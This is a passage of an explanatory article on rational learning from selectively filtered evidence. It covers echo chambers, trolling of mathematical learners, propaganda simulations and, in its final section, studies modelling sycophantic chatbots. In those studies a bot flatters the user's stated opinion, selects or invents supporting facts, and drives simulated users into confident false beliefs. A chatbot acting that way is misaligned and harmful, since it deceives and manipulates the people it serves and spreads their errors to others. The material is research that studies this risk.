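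This changes if there is a second unknown. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) discuss a medical test whose meaning depends on the patient's blood sugar. Suppose that 80% of sick patients with high blood sugar test positive, as do 80% of healthy patients with low blood sugar, but only 20% of other patients do. Two doctors agree on these rates but not about the patient. The first thinks there is an 80% chance that the patient is sick and an 80% chance that the patient has high blood sugar, while the second puts each at 20%. When the test comes back positive, the first doctor's confidence that the patient is sick rises to 89.5%, while the second doctor's falls to 10.5%.

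In the examples of the doctors and of sources X and Y, people move apart on one question because they disagree about another. *Bayesian Polarization* shows that people can move apart on every question at once. In one of its examples, the best economic policy and the best immigration policy may each be liberal or conservative. A left-leaning voter thinks there is a 3/8 chance that both should be liberal, a 1/8 chance that both should be conservative and a 1/4 chance of each mixed combination. A right-leaning voter has the 3/8 and the 1/8 the other way round.

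Suppose both voters learn that the correct policies are either both liberal or both conservative. The left-leaning voter's confidence in the liberal economic policy rises from 62.5% to 75%, and the right-leaning voter's falls from 37.5% to 25%. The same happens on immigration. More evidence of this kind cannot bring their beliefs back together, because it doesn't distinguish between the two remaining combinations.

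But the voters move in the same direction on whether the liberal policy is right on both issues. Both become twice as confident that it is, the left-leaning voter going from 3/8 to 3/4 and the right-leaning voter from 1/8 to 1/4. *Bayesian Polarization* proves that some agreement of this kind is unavoidable. Survey questions usually cover one issue at a time, so they could not detect it. The model does not show that opinion in any country has divided for this reason.

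### When a like-minded source is the better choice

It can be reasonable for someone with time for only one source to choose one that leans their way, even if they know exactly how every source is biased. *Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2019) models someone who must guess whether the answer is Blue or Red and can consult either a Blue outlet or a Red one. Each outlet reports the answer truthfully if it knows it, and otherwise reports its own colour.

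Suppose the person is 80% confident in Blue, and each outlet knows the answer half the time. If the Blue outlet says Red, it must be telling the truth, so the person should switch. They would then be wrong only when the answer is Red and the Blue outlet doesn't know, which happens 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the time. If the Red outlet says Red, Blue is still twice as probable, so the person should ignore the report. They would then be wrong 20% of the time, the same as if they had consulted neither outlet. At this confidence, the Red outlet is the better choice only if it is less than a quarter as likely as the Blue outlet to misreport when the answer is the other colour.

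The like-minded outlet is valuable because it sometimes reports unwelcome news, which is decisive. If it always reported Blue, its reports would carry no information.

Hu, Li and Tan (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Echo Chambers*, extend this idea to groups whose members can also learn from one another. Each person has a default choice, such as a party they will vote for unless they learn that its candidate is worse. Each can follow an outlet that favours this default and reports news only if the default is wrong. If attention is scarce, the population is large or people strongly prefer their defaults, everyone follows the outlet on their own side and listens only to like-minded people.

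Suppose someone is undecided about the facts and has a 63% chance of hearing the outlet's message if there is one. Hearing nothing raises their confidence in the default from 50% to 73%. This happens about 68% of the time. Otherwise, they learn that the default is wrong and switch. An outside observer would see most people grow more sure of themselves after hearing only from their own side, and a few suddenly change their minds, even though everyone had interpreted the evidence correctly.

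Forcing everyone to use a source that covers both sides can make members of these groups worse off. People can now pass on messages about either side, so each person relies more on others and pays less attention to the original source, and the group learns less in total. This result depends on the assumption that messages are always true and that everyone knows when to expect them. Someone who misjudges how often their outlet reports unwelcome news is in Bob's position and may become certain of a falsehood.

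### Missing voices and distrusted voices

Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles, which omit outside voices, from echo chambers, which teach their members to distrust those voices. Likelihood ratios can express this distinction. Nguyen's full definition of an echo chamber also requires members to share certain core beliefs, including beliefs that support this distrust.

Suppose a learner is 80% confident of a claim, and an outside expert says it is false. A learner in a bubble who thinks such experts are right 80% of the time drops to 50%. A learner in an echo chamber might believe that outsiders deny the claim 95% of the time whether it is true or not, and would stay at 80%. If the learner instead believes that outsiders always deny the claim when it is true, in order to suppress it, but only 80% of the time when it is false, the denial raises the learner's confidence to 83%.

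Nguyen calls this last case a disagreement-reinforcement mechanism. For example, a cult leader teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control the minds of all outsiders and will make them call the group a cult. When outsiders do call it a cult, the followers take this as confirmation of the teaching. Nguyen builds on Jamieson and Cappella's study of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who attacked the mainstream media in general and explained to his listeners why anyone would disagree with him.

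The philosopher Endre Begby calls a related tactic evidential preemption. It typically takes the form "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". *Evidential Preemption* (Begby 2021) starts from the observation that people who are justified in believing a speaker are generally also justified in assuming that the speaker has considered a large and representative sample of the evidence. A speaker who mentions the opponents' view seems to have taken it into account already. The hearer then expects opponents to say q, so when one later does, it gives the hearer little reason to change their mind. Nguyen adds that the successful prediction may give followers some reason to trust the speaker more.

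Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, accepts that people plausibly use this tactic often, but disputes Begby's view of how it changes what the hearer ought to believe. Simple Bayesian arithmetic suggests that the tactic has limits. Predicting that opponents will disagree is as easy for a fraud as for an honest speaker, so the likelihood ratio between honesty and fraud is close to 1, and the prediction should hardly increase the hearer's trust. The warning also covers only what the speaker foresaw. If an opponent produces a measurement or document that the speaker did not mention, the hearer has new evidence and should weigh it.

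### Whether these learners are rational

Bayes' rule specifies how to revise beliefs but not which beliefs to start with. Someone who begins with 99% trust in a cult leader can update correctly on everything they hear and remain deeply mistaken. Nguyen answers the objection that such trust was unreasonable from the start by arguing that everyone has to trust others, since nobody can check everything, and that some people grow up in echo chambers and never chose whom to trust. Such people may reason well and be led further astray by doing so. Nguyen thinks this reduces their responsibility for their beliefs.

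Another objection is that the learners in Gentzkow and colleagues' model are certain that their own opinions have no political slant. Bayes' rule does not require this certainty, and considerable psychological evidence suggests that it is mistaken. Gentzkow and colleagues respond that a learner must trust something, because otherwise the learner could not tell a perfectly accurate source from one that always reported the opposite of the truth. They also show that their main results still hold if learners acknowledge a small bias. But a learner who seriously considered the possibility of a larger bias would have less reason to prefer the conservative source in the table.

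Some distrust that looks rational comes from a mistake in updating, such as counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a learner is 80% confident of a claim, and a source that is equally likely to be reliable or a guesser says it is false. The learner's confidence should fall to 57%. Now suppose the learner first lowers their trust in the source from 50% to 29%, because it denied something that seems true, and then uses the lower figure to weigh the same denial. Their confidence falls only to 69%, because they have used their prior belief in the claim twice, once to discredit the source and again to resist what it said. Gentzkow and colleagues cite a model by Cheng and Hsiaw in which people combine claims and credibility incorrectly and remain divided as a result.

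Another mistake is to count people who repeat the same source as independent witnesses. Nguyen imagines a group of disciples who repeat whatever Guru Jane tells them. If Jane is right 80% of the time, her word multiplies the odds of a claim by 4, and ten disciples repeating it add nothing. A learner who treated the ten as independent witnesses would multiply the odds by about a million. Members of an echo chamber also tell one another that outsiders are unreliable, so this mistake can make them almost certain that they should not listen to anyone who might correct it.

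## Why working out the filter can be beyond any computable learner

A learner who is unsure of the selection rule could spread a prior over every rule the source might follow. A computer can easily do this for a coin and three or four rules, but no program can do it in every case, because a source might say things whose consequences no program can work out.

The clearest cases come from mathematics, where standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about provable claims. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call such a reasoner logically omniscient. A computable learner, meaning one whose probabilities a program can calculate, cannot be logically omniscient.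 Logicians have proved that no program can answer yes or no for every statement of arithmetic and always say yes to the provable ones and no to the disprovable ones. Most of the results below rest on this proof.

### A mathematician misled by true theorems

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, the AI researcher Abram Demski imagines a "troll" who shows a mathematician proofs of true theorems, choosing which to show and in what order. The mathematician is a computable learner who updates on each theorem by Bayes' rule. Demski shows that the troll can push the mathematician's belief in an unsettled statement as high or as low as it likes, as often as it likes.

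Suppose A is an open conjecture to which the learner gives a probability of 50%. The learner has not calculated a certain digit of π, which is in fact 4, and gives each possible digit a probability of 10%. The digit has nothing to do with A, so the learner's probabilities are:

| | Digit is 4 | Digit is not 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| A is false | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The troll now proves "if A is true, the digit is 4", which is a theorem because the digit is 4. The theorem rules out the top right cell, which leaves A with 0.05 out of 0.55, or 9%. The troll can then use two more digits the learner hasn't calculated to prove two theorems of the form "if A is false, the digit is such-and-such". Each multiplies the odds on A by ten, so the learner ends up 91% confident in A. If the troll had announced that the first digit was 4, the odds would have returned to even, but it doesn't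 reveal this.

A learner could protect itself here by calculating the digits. But there is always some theorem T that the learner thinks is at most 50% likely if A is true. Otherwise, given A, every provable statement would have a probability above one half and every disprovable statement a probability below it. Comparing each probability with one half would then sort provable statements from disprovable ones, which no program can do. The troll can therefore search for such a T and prove "if A, then T". This statement is certain to be true if A is false and at most 50% likely if A is true, so the odds on A fall by at least half. The troll can repeat this for ever, and can push the odds up by using the same method on "not A".

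Demski first proved this for a learner who updates on the fact that a statement is provable, using a logic called GLS. Demski later called that choice of model "highly questionable" in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*. The simpler version above, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, does not need that model.

Real mathematicians sometimes reason in a similar way. The Banach–Tarski theorem uses the axiom of choice to show that a ball can be split into a few pieces that fit together into two balls, each the same size as the original. Demski notes that learning of this result may make someone doubt the axiom. He worries less about malicious colleagues than about learners that mislead themselves, which a program could do by searching for proofs in an unfortunate order.

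### Predicting the troll

The learner in the example made the familiar mistake of updating on the theorem but not on the fact that it had been shown the theorem. If it had known that the troll would say "if A is true, the digit is" and then name the correct digit, it would have expected to hear "4" with a 10% chance whether A was true or false, so hearing "4" would not have changed its belief in A.

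Demski's *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* sketches a proof that a learner can be good at predicting what the troll will prove next and still be misled, if it updates on the theorems alone. The troll can go through all the theorems of arithmetic in some simple order, proving "if A, then T" for each theorem T. Each proof multiplies the learner's odds on A by the probability it gave T assuming A is true. The product of all these factors is the probability, assuming A, that every theorem is true. For a consistent computable learner this is zero, so the odds on A sink towards zero. This can happen even if the troll isn't clever and the learner has far more computing power.

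### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a computable prior that no troll can manipulate in this way. As Demski explains in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018), the learner imagines a sequence of true sentences, each drawn at random from a fixed distribution that gives every sentence some chance. A draw is discarded if it contradicts the sentences already in the sequence by the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". The prior probability of a sentence is the probability that it eventually appears in the sequence. When someone proves a theorem, the learner updates on the event that this theorem came next in the sequence.

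Suppose each draw has a 1% chance of being A and a 1% chance of being "not A". Until the announcements settle A by simple logic, A might come next, so the learner's probability for A cannot fall below 1%. "Not A" might also come next, so that probability cannot rise above 99%. A troll can still move the learner a long way between these bounds, but not for ever. Demski's post also proves that the learner's beliefs converge to a limit that depends only on which sentences nature eventually announces, not on their order.

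The proof of convergence relies on only finitely many sentences having much chance of being drawn. Nature will almost certainly draw A or "not A" before it draws anything outside some large finite set. The sentences in that set have finitely many logical connections among them, so the troll eventually runs out of new ones to reveal. Later theorems can involve only sentences that the learner expects to be drawn long after A has been settled, and these hardly affect its belief in A.

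This learner is safe because it assumes one selection rule, random drawing, and never revises it. If a troll proved a thousand theorems that count against A, the learner would still expect the next sentence to be a random draw. It therefore cannot learn that a source is biased, or that a source is reliable enough at proving theorems that its next result deserves belief in advance.

In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018), Appel tried to add this kind of learning but met an obstacle. Eisenstat's probabilities are computable because the learner can work out a time by which either A or its negation will almost certainly have turned up. If the learner allows that its source may be running a program that produces an endless list, it loses this guarantee, because the program might run for any length of time without mentioning A. Appel proposed that the learner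 instead learn which quick tests the announced sentences always pass, but left several problems with this idea unsolved.

### Demski's argument about honest speakers

Two years later Demski turned this obstacle into a general argument about selected evidence. Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), considers a listener who hears a series of statements from a speaker and updates on the fact that the speaker made them, as the standard remedy requires. Demski argues that such a listener cannot meet all four of these conditions:

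- The listener has a rich set of hypotheses, which gives some probability to the speaker's working through any list of statements that a program could produce.
- The listener believes that the speaker is honest. The speaker may leave things out, but given that the speaker claims X, the listener is certain of X.
- The listener is minimally consistent, so its probabilities for a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
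- The listener's beliefs are computable.

The proof starts with a program that lists all the theorems of arithmetic. A listener with a rich set of hypotheses gives some probability to the hypothesis that the speaker is following this program. If the speaker is, that hypothesis predicts every statement correctly, and the listener's confidence in it will pass one half after finitely many statements. Say the confidence reaches 60%.

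If the speaker has not yet mentioned a theorem T, the hypothesis implies that the speaker will claim T at some particular time, perhaps in a billion years. The listener must therefore already give at least 60% probability to the speaker claiming T at that time. Because the listener believes the speaker, it must also give T at least 60%, and minimal consistency then limits "not T" to 40%. The same is true for every theorem, so a program that calculated the listener's beliefs could compare each probability with one half to separate provable statements from disprovable ones, which no program can do.

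Demski labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and gives only a sketch of the proof. The difficulty is keeping the listener's beliefs about the world consistent with its beliefs about the speaker, and it can arise even when the listener knows exactly what the speaker will say next. A Bayesian who accepts a hypothesis must accept all its consequences at once, including those that would take a billion years to calculate.

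The speaker in the proof also hides nothing, since it eventually states every theorem. The listener fails because it is both open-minded about the speaker and trusting of what the speaker says. The argument therefore rules out a completely general method of allowing for selection, but it does not show that allowing for selection is hard in any particular case.

### Two objections

One objection is that ideal Bayesians are logically omniscient, so the argument only shows that real reasoners fall short of the ideal. A logically omniscient listener would have no difficulty, because it would be certain of every theorem before the speaker said anything. Demski replies that assuming omniscience gives up computability from the start, which would make any result about computational difficulty trivial. The argument therefore assumes only minimal consistency, which a computable learner can easily achieve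 on its own.

Demski says the argument does not need complete trust, in reply to another objection, that nobody should trust any observation completely. If the listener is 90% sure of whatever the speaker claims, and 60% sure that the speaker is listing the theorems, it must give each theorem a probability of at least 54%. Because the listener's confidence in the hypothesis can rise towards 100%, any fixed level of trust above one half will eventually be enough to put that probability above one half. A listener could avoid this by trusting the speaker less on harder questions, but it would then be unable to learn much from anyone who knew more than it did.

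Noise in the evidence does help with a different problem. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, construct two quantities whose joint probabilities a program can calculate, although no program can calculate the probabilities of one given the exact value of the other. Adding independent random error with a suitably smooth distribution to the measurement makes the calculation possible. But Demski's speaker makes statements in words, which are discrete, and Ackerman and colleagues prove that conditioning on discrete evidence is computable whenever the joint probabilities are. The obstacle for Demski's listener is that no program can calculate its joint probabilities for what is true and what the speaker will say.

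### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues give up exact Bayesian updating and treat the learner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim A pays one dollar if A is true, and a learner who gives A a probability of 40% will buy or sell shares at 40 cents. Each day the learner sees the theorems proved so far and sets new prices. The learner is a logical inductor if no trader who uses a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. They prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any order of theorems that a program can generate.

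This is enough to stop endless trolling. Suppose a troll made the price of A alternate forever between below 40 cents and above 60 cents. A trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high price, making at least 20 cents per round and never holding more than one share. The trader's profits would grow without limit, which a logical inductor does not allow, so its price for A must settle. *Logical Induction* also proves that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, and that they reach 0 or 1 only for statements that can be disproved or proved.

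A logical inductor can also learn to trust a source. If a fast program keeps producing statements that turn out to be theorems, a trader can profit by buying its new statements whenever they are cheap. The learner must therefore come to price them near one dollar long before anyone proves them.

These guarantees concern the long run, so a troll may still mislead a logical inductor for a very long time before the inductor's beliefs settle. With Eisenstat's prior, different orders of theorems lead to the same limit, but the convergence theorem does not guarantee this for logical inductors. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

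### Ordinary sources

Few readers need to consider every program that a newspaper might be running. Someone who wonders whether a company publishes all its drug trials or only the successful ones has a simple causal model of the source, with four combinations, because the drug either works or does not and the company follows one of two rules. These hypotheses are not rich enough to meet Demski's first condition, so the impossibility argument does not apply, and a pocket calculator is enough for the updating. But the company may be following a third rule that the reader never considered, which is the risk that Berk's theorem describes.

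Even a simple model can require an impractical amount of calculation when sources listen to one another. In *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*, Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018) study fully rational people who each receive a private clue, then repeatedly tell their neighbours which state of the world they think most likely. These people will probably all agree in the end. But Hązła and colleagues prove that working out what someone in the network should believe is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems. Telling whether that person should be almost certain of one state or almost certain of the other is just as hard. This result concerns the worst networks, and many real ones may be much easier.

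*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* (2023), a reply to Demski, makes a similar claim about the press. It describes two camps of news outlets whose reliability the reader does not know. If the reader believes one camp, most of its outlets look trustworthy and most of the other camp's look untrustworthy, so a single report might tip the reader from one picture of the world to the other. The post cites theorems on how hard it can be to find that tipping point, but it does not prove that they apply to news. One commenter asked for a precise definition of the network and a proof. Another pointed out that readers can often read the court ruling, the text of the law or the scientific paper themselves instead of relying on the outlets.

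## Computer simulations of selective sharing and of agreeable chatbots

When many people share evidence, or a source adapts to what the learner has just said, it can be hard to work out on paper what everyone will end up believing. Researchers therefore simulate the model thousands of times with random evidence and count how often the learners reach false beliefs. Most of the simulated learners below apply Bayes' rule correctly but treat selected reports as a random sample.

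### A propagandist who shares only genuine results

In 1954 the American tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates this tactic. In its model, scientists compare two options, such as two medical treatments. Treatment A is known to work half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 55% or 45%.

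In each round, the scientists who think B is probably better test it on patients, share the results with their contacts and update by Bayes' rule. Policymakers do no research, start out favouring A and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and shows the policymakers only those in which B worked less than half the time.

Under many settings of the model, the scientists become more than 99% confident that B is better while the policymakers become nearly certain that it is worse. This happens even though nobody falsifies anything and the propagandist has no influence on the scientists.

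Weatherall and colleagues describe this as a tug of war between the scientists and the propagandist. Each success with B multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same amount, so the outcome depends only on the difference between the numbers of successes and failures. Suppose 20 scientists each test B on ten patients. On average, a study has one more success than failures. But about 26% of studies have fewer than five successes, and these average three more failures than successes. The propagandist passes on about five of them per round, with a combined total of about 16 more failures than successes.

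A policymaker must therefore hear directly from at least 16 of the 20 scientists to move towards the truth. One who hears from ten receives about six more failures than successes per round, and each round the odds on B fall to less than a third of what they were.

These policymakers also count some studies twice, once from the scientist and again from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the duplicates, the propagandist had less influence but could still mislead people. In the example, a policymaker who ignored duplicates would need to hear from nine scientists instead of 16.

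Knowing the selection rule would help much more. If B is better, about five of the 20 studies should go against it, and if B is worse, about ten should. A policymaker who received exactly five unfavourable studies, and knew that the propagandist passes on every such study, could multiply the odds that B is better by about 15 from that number alone.

### Small studies and large communities

The propagandist depends on studies whose results are misleading by chance, which happens more often in small studies. The figures below are for 20 scientists testing a treatment that works 55% of the time, with duplicates counted.

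| Patients per study | Studies that wrongly favour A | Surplus failures the propagandist passes on per round | Surplus successes from each scientist consulted | Scientists a policymaker must consult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 9 | 0.1 | More than there are |
| 10 | 26% | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 100 | 13% | 16 | 10 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.1 | 100 | 1 |

A bigger difference between the treatments has a similar effect. If B works 70% of the time, only 5% of ten-patient studies favour A.

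More research does not necessarily help policymakers. If the scientific community grows but policymakers keep listening to the same number of scientists, they hear no more from scientists directly, while the propagandist has more misleading studies to choose from. With ten patients per study, a policymaker who consults ten scientists is drawn towards the truth in a community of 12 but away from it in a community of 13. A long scientific debate can also do harm. Zollman had found earlier that scientists who share results less widely take longer to agree but are more often right. Weatherall and colleagues found that, when the propagandist is drawing policymakers away from the truth, this delay leaves more time to mislead them.

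The propagandist can instead pay for original research and publish only the favourable results. Adding scientists then always helps the policymakers, because the propagandist cannot use their work. With a fixed budget, the propagandist does best to run the smallest studies possible. If 50 patients are treated in 50 separate studies, the propagandist can publish about 22 failures and no successes. Five studies of ten patients each give a publishable surplus of about four failures over successes on average, and one study of 50 gives about one. Weatherall and colleagues argue that sharing other people's results is often the better tactic when the community is large and the question is hard, because it is cheaper and harder to discredit. They recommend that funders support a few large studies, or that scientists pool small ones before publishing.

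Historians had already documented the tobacco campaign, but they could not rerun the 1950s without it to see whether opinion would have changed sooner. In a simulation, researchers can remove the propagandist and leave everything else alone. The results show that selective sharing could have been enough to cause the delay, but the size of the effect depends on settings that nobody has measured for tobacco. The researchers don't claim that their model proves the campaign worked this way.

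### Balance, extremes and exaggeration

A journalist with no wish to mislead can have a similar but weaker effect. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a reporter who gives policymakers one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, because the results favouring B were stronger on average, but often much more slowly. With ten-patient studies and a 55% success rate, a balanced pair of results carries about a quarter as much evidence as two chosen at random.

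*The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall, 2023) extended this to readers trying to learn the usual size of a quantity, such as the severity of hurricane seasons. The severities follow a normal distribution, and the model sets the level that the public considers typical at zero. Journalists may exaggerate how far each season was from that level, report only extreme seasons, or report equal numbers of mild and severe ones. The reader assumes that the reports are an accurate random sample and fits a normal distribution to them by Bayes' rule. Mohseni and colleagues ran each combination of settings 1,000 times, with 1,000 reports per run.

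Suppose that the climate has changed, so that the true average is now 1, with a variance of 1. In the long run, a reader would infer the following:

| Reporting practice | Average the reader infers | Variance the reader infers |
|---|---|---|
| Every season, reported accurately | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every season, exaggerated twofold | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Only seasons more than 1 from "normal" | 1.66 | 0.77 |
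| Equal numbers above and below "normal" | 0.38 | 1.24 |

Balanced reporting hides most of the change because the public's idea of normal is out of date. If the true average were still zero, balance would do no harm. Mohseni and colleagues point out that balanced reporting could create a vicious circle, in which the public's errors determine what journalists consider extreme or fair, and the resulting reports reinforce those errors.

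They then gave readers a confirmation bias, which made them more likely to ignore a report the further it was from what they expected. Reporting only extremes now split the readers. Those who started on the mild side came to believe that most seasons are mild, those on the severe side came to believe the opposite, and some who started in the middle went either way by chance. Balanced reporting could cause the same split. It had reduced the errors of unbiased readers on average, because it offset the other two practices, but it increased the errors of readers with confirmation bias. These biased readers are no longer following Bayes' rule, since they discard evidence for being unexpected.

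### A chatbot that agrees with its user

Unlike the propagandist, who always pushes in the same direction, a sycophantic chatbot pushes users in whatever direction they already lean. In February 2026, Kartik Chandra and three colleagues at MIT and the University of Washington published a model of how this might produce "delusional spiralling", in which people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* describes the model in detail.

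The user wants to know whether something is true, for instance whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are safe, but she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current beliefs. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately collects two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of supporting the truth and a 2/5 chance of supporting the falsehood.
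3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply is whatever will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion she has just stated, whether or not it is true.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the user says vaccines are dangerous, and the day's two facts are a study that found no link between vaccines and autism and a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. An impartial bot is equally likely to report either. A sycophantic bot reports the allergic reaction, or invents a study that did find a link.

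The bot's sycophancy rate is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues tried eleven rates from 0 to 1 and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each. They counted a conversation as catastrophic if the user's confidence in the falsehood ever reached 99%. Each report changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so reaching 99% takes 12 more reports for the falsehood than against it.

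Chandra and colleagues' "naive" user assumes that every reply is impartial. With an impartial bot, she very rarely reaches the threshold, and the 1/k bound limits the chance to about 1%. With a bot that is always sycophantic, she reaches it half the time. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) reran the model with 50 rounds and found that the user reached the threshold 44.5% of the time when the bot was sycophantic in 80% of its replies, and 50.6% of the time when it always was. The increase over an impartial bot was already statistically significant when 10% of replies were sycophantic.

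The user's statements keep the spiral going. Once she is almost certain of the falsehood, she nearly always states it, and the bot then supports it in all its sycophantic replies and 40% of its impartial ones. If the sycophancy rate is above one sixth, more than half of the replies support the falsehood, and her confidence in it tends to keep rising. If the rate is below one sixth, the impartial replies eventually lead her back to the truth, although her confidence in the falsehood may already have passed 99%.

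To separate the effect of sycophancy from that of making things up, Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that makes up replies at random. It misled users less often than the sycophantic bot at every rate above zero. If all its replies are random, the user's odds drift in no consistent direction and reach the threshold within 100 rounds about 23% of the time, compared with half the time for the sycophantic bot.

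### A bot that reports only true facts

Many developers try to make chatbots more reliable by having them look up and cite sources. Chandra and colleagues modelled this with a bot that never invents facts. In its sycophantic replies, the bot reports whichever of its two facts better supports the user's opinion. The naive user reached 99% confidence in the falsehood much less often than with a bot that could invent facts, but still significantly more often than with an impartial bot, even at a sycophancy rate of 10%.

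This bot is safer partly because it has only two facts. At least one of them supports the falsehood 64% of the time, so the bot often has no supporting fact to offer when a convinced user asks for agreement. Her false belief sustains itself only if the sycophancy rate is above about 42%. If the bot had ten facts, at least one would support the falsehood 99% of the time, and the threshold would fall to about 17%, almost the same as for a bot that can invent facts. A real chatbot with web access usually has far more than two facts, so the simulation probably overstates how much a rule against inventing facts would help.

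Chandra and colleagues describe their user as an ideal Bayesian. The naive user does apply Bayes' rule perfectly, but she assigns zero probability to the bot being sycophantic, so the 1/k bound doesn't apply to her. The result that half of users end up deluded therefore shows how badly selection neglect can mislead someone. It doesn't contradict the proofs, which assume that the learner knows the selection rule.

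### Users who suspect the bot

Chandra and colleagues' "informed" user is closer to the ideal. She knows how the bot chooses its sycophantic replies but not how often it gives them. She starts by treating every sycophancy rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates her beliefs about the rate and the vaccines together.

On average she learns roughly how sycophantic the bot is. If it is very sycophantic, she discounts what it says and stays near 50%, and if it is mostly impartial, she moves towards the truth. PPC Land notes that the chart of catastrophic rates needs an axis reaching only 1.5% for informed users, compared with 60% for naive users. When the bot could invent facts, sycophancy rates between 10% and 50% gave informed users a significantly higher catastrophic rate than an impartial bot did. The catastrophic rate fell at sycophancy rates of 60% and above, because such frequent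 agreement is easy to detect.

The 1/k bound applies to this user because she considers the bot's real behaviour possible. But the limit of about 1% applies to the average chance across all the sycophancy rates she thinks possible, so the chance can be above 1% at some rates if it is lower at others. For rates within a given tenth of the range, the bound guarantees only that the average chance is no more than about 10%.

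A sycophantic bot limited to true facts misled informed users more often than one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because selected truths leave fewer statistical traces than inventions do. At sycophancy rates of 20% or more, the bot limited to true facts also misled these users significantly more often than an impartial bot did.

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user to the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, who knows the prosecutor's strategy and is still swayed by it. They conclude that warning people about sycophancy helps but cannot remove the risk, and that even a small increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots. Both points are right, but the informed user's risk rises much less than the naive user's.

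### Data drawn from the user's own hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths (2026) model a similar spiral mathematically in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their user also states a hypothesis with probability proportional to her belief in it. The bot replies with the sort of example she would expect to see if that hypothesis were true, and she mistakes it for a new observation of the world.

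Let P(h) be her current probability for hypothesis h. She states hypothesis g with probability P(g), and the bot then produces example d with probability P(d | g). The overall chance that she sees d is therefore

Σ P(g) × P(d | g) = P(d), summing over every hypothesis g

Before the bot replied, she gave exactly this probability to seeing d. Her posteriors for h must therefore average to her prior, P(h), as they do for a learner who is right about the source.

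Her beliefs therefore do not change on average. The calculation does not depend on the truth, so the conversation cannot bring her closer to it. A user who knew how the bot produced its examples would learn nothing from them and keep her prior.

A user who doesn't know this becomes more and more certain. As long as two hypotheses that predict different examples both have some probability, each new example shifts her belief between them, so her beliefs can settle only when one hypothesis has all the probability. Her final probability for a hypothesis h, averaged over conversations, is still P(h), so she must end up certain of h in a fraction P(h) of them. Her chance of becoming certain of something false therefore equals the total probability she first gave to false hypotheses, which is 80% if she gave the truth 20%. The same is true if she chooses a hypothesis once, in proportion to her beliefs,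 and repeats it in every round.

Chandra and colleagues' bot is more extreme because it always picks the most agreeable reply instead of a typical one. This amplifies the user's initial leaning. A naive user who starts 70% confident of the truth would become certain of the falsehood in 30% of conversations with Batista and Griffiths's bot, but in only about 9% with an always-sycophantic bot like Chandra's. If she starts 70% confident of the falsehood, she would become certain of it in 70% and about 91% of conversations, respectively. Batista and Griffiths also tested their account on people, in an experiment described with the laboratory studies in the next section.

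### What users tell other people

Konigsberg added a third person to Chandra and colleagues' model. After 50 rounds with the bot, the user talks with a listener for ten rounds, offering observations that reflect her own beliefs. The listener treats them as honest evidence. If the bot was always sycophantic and the user was naive, the listener's average confidence in the truth was 11.4 percentage points lower than if the bot had been impartial. If the user was informed, it was still 9.8 points lower, although fewer than 0.2% of informed users were themselves deluded. Konigsberg concludes that being on guard protects the user but not the people she talks to.

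Most of this effect probably comes from lost learning rather than the spread of false beliefs. An always-sycophantic bot gives the user no information about the truth, so she has none to pass on, and a listener who starts at 50% stays there on average. The listener in the comparison does better only because the user has learned something from an impartial bot. The listener's one real mistake is to count the user's opinions as new observations and so grow more confident, in one direction or the other, without evidence.

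### How much depends on the model

When a spiral begins can depend on the model's assumptions. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models a user whose opinion drifts back towards a personal baseline when nothing reinforces it. The strength of the feedback is the bot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. If the user has no initial leaning, feedback below a threshold has no lasting effect, but above it her opinion moves to one side or the other and stays there.

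In one version of their model, the threshold is 1. She settles at about 83% confidence with feedback of 1.5 and about 90% with feedback of 2. She never becomes certain, because the pull back to the baseline grows with her confidence. Chandra and colleagues' user has no such pull, and even slight sycophancy increases her risk. Neither model's equations are based on measurements of how people's opinions change.

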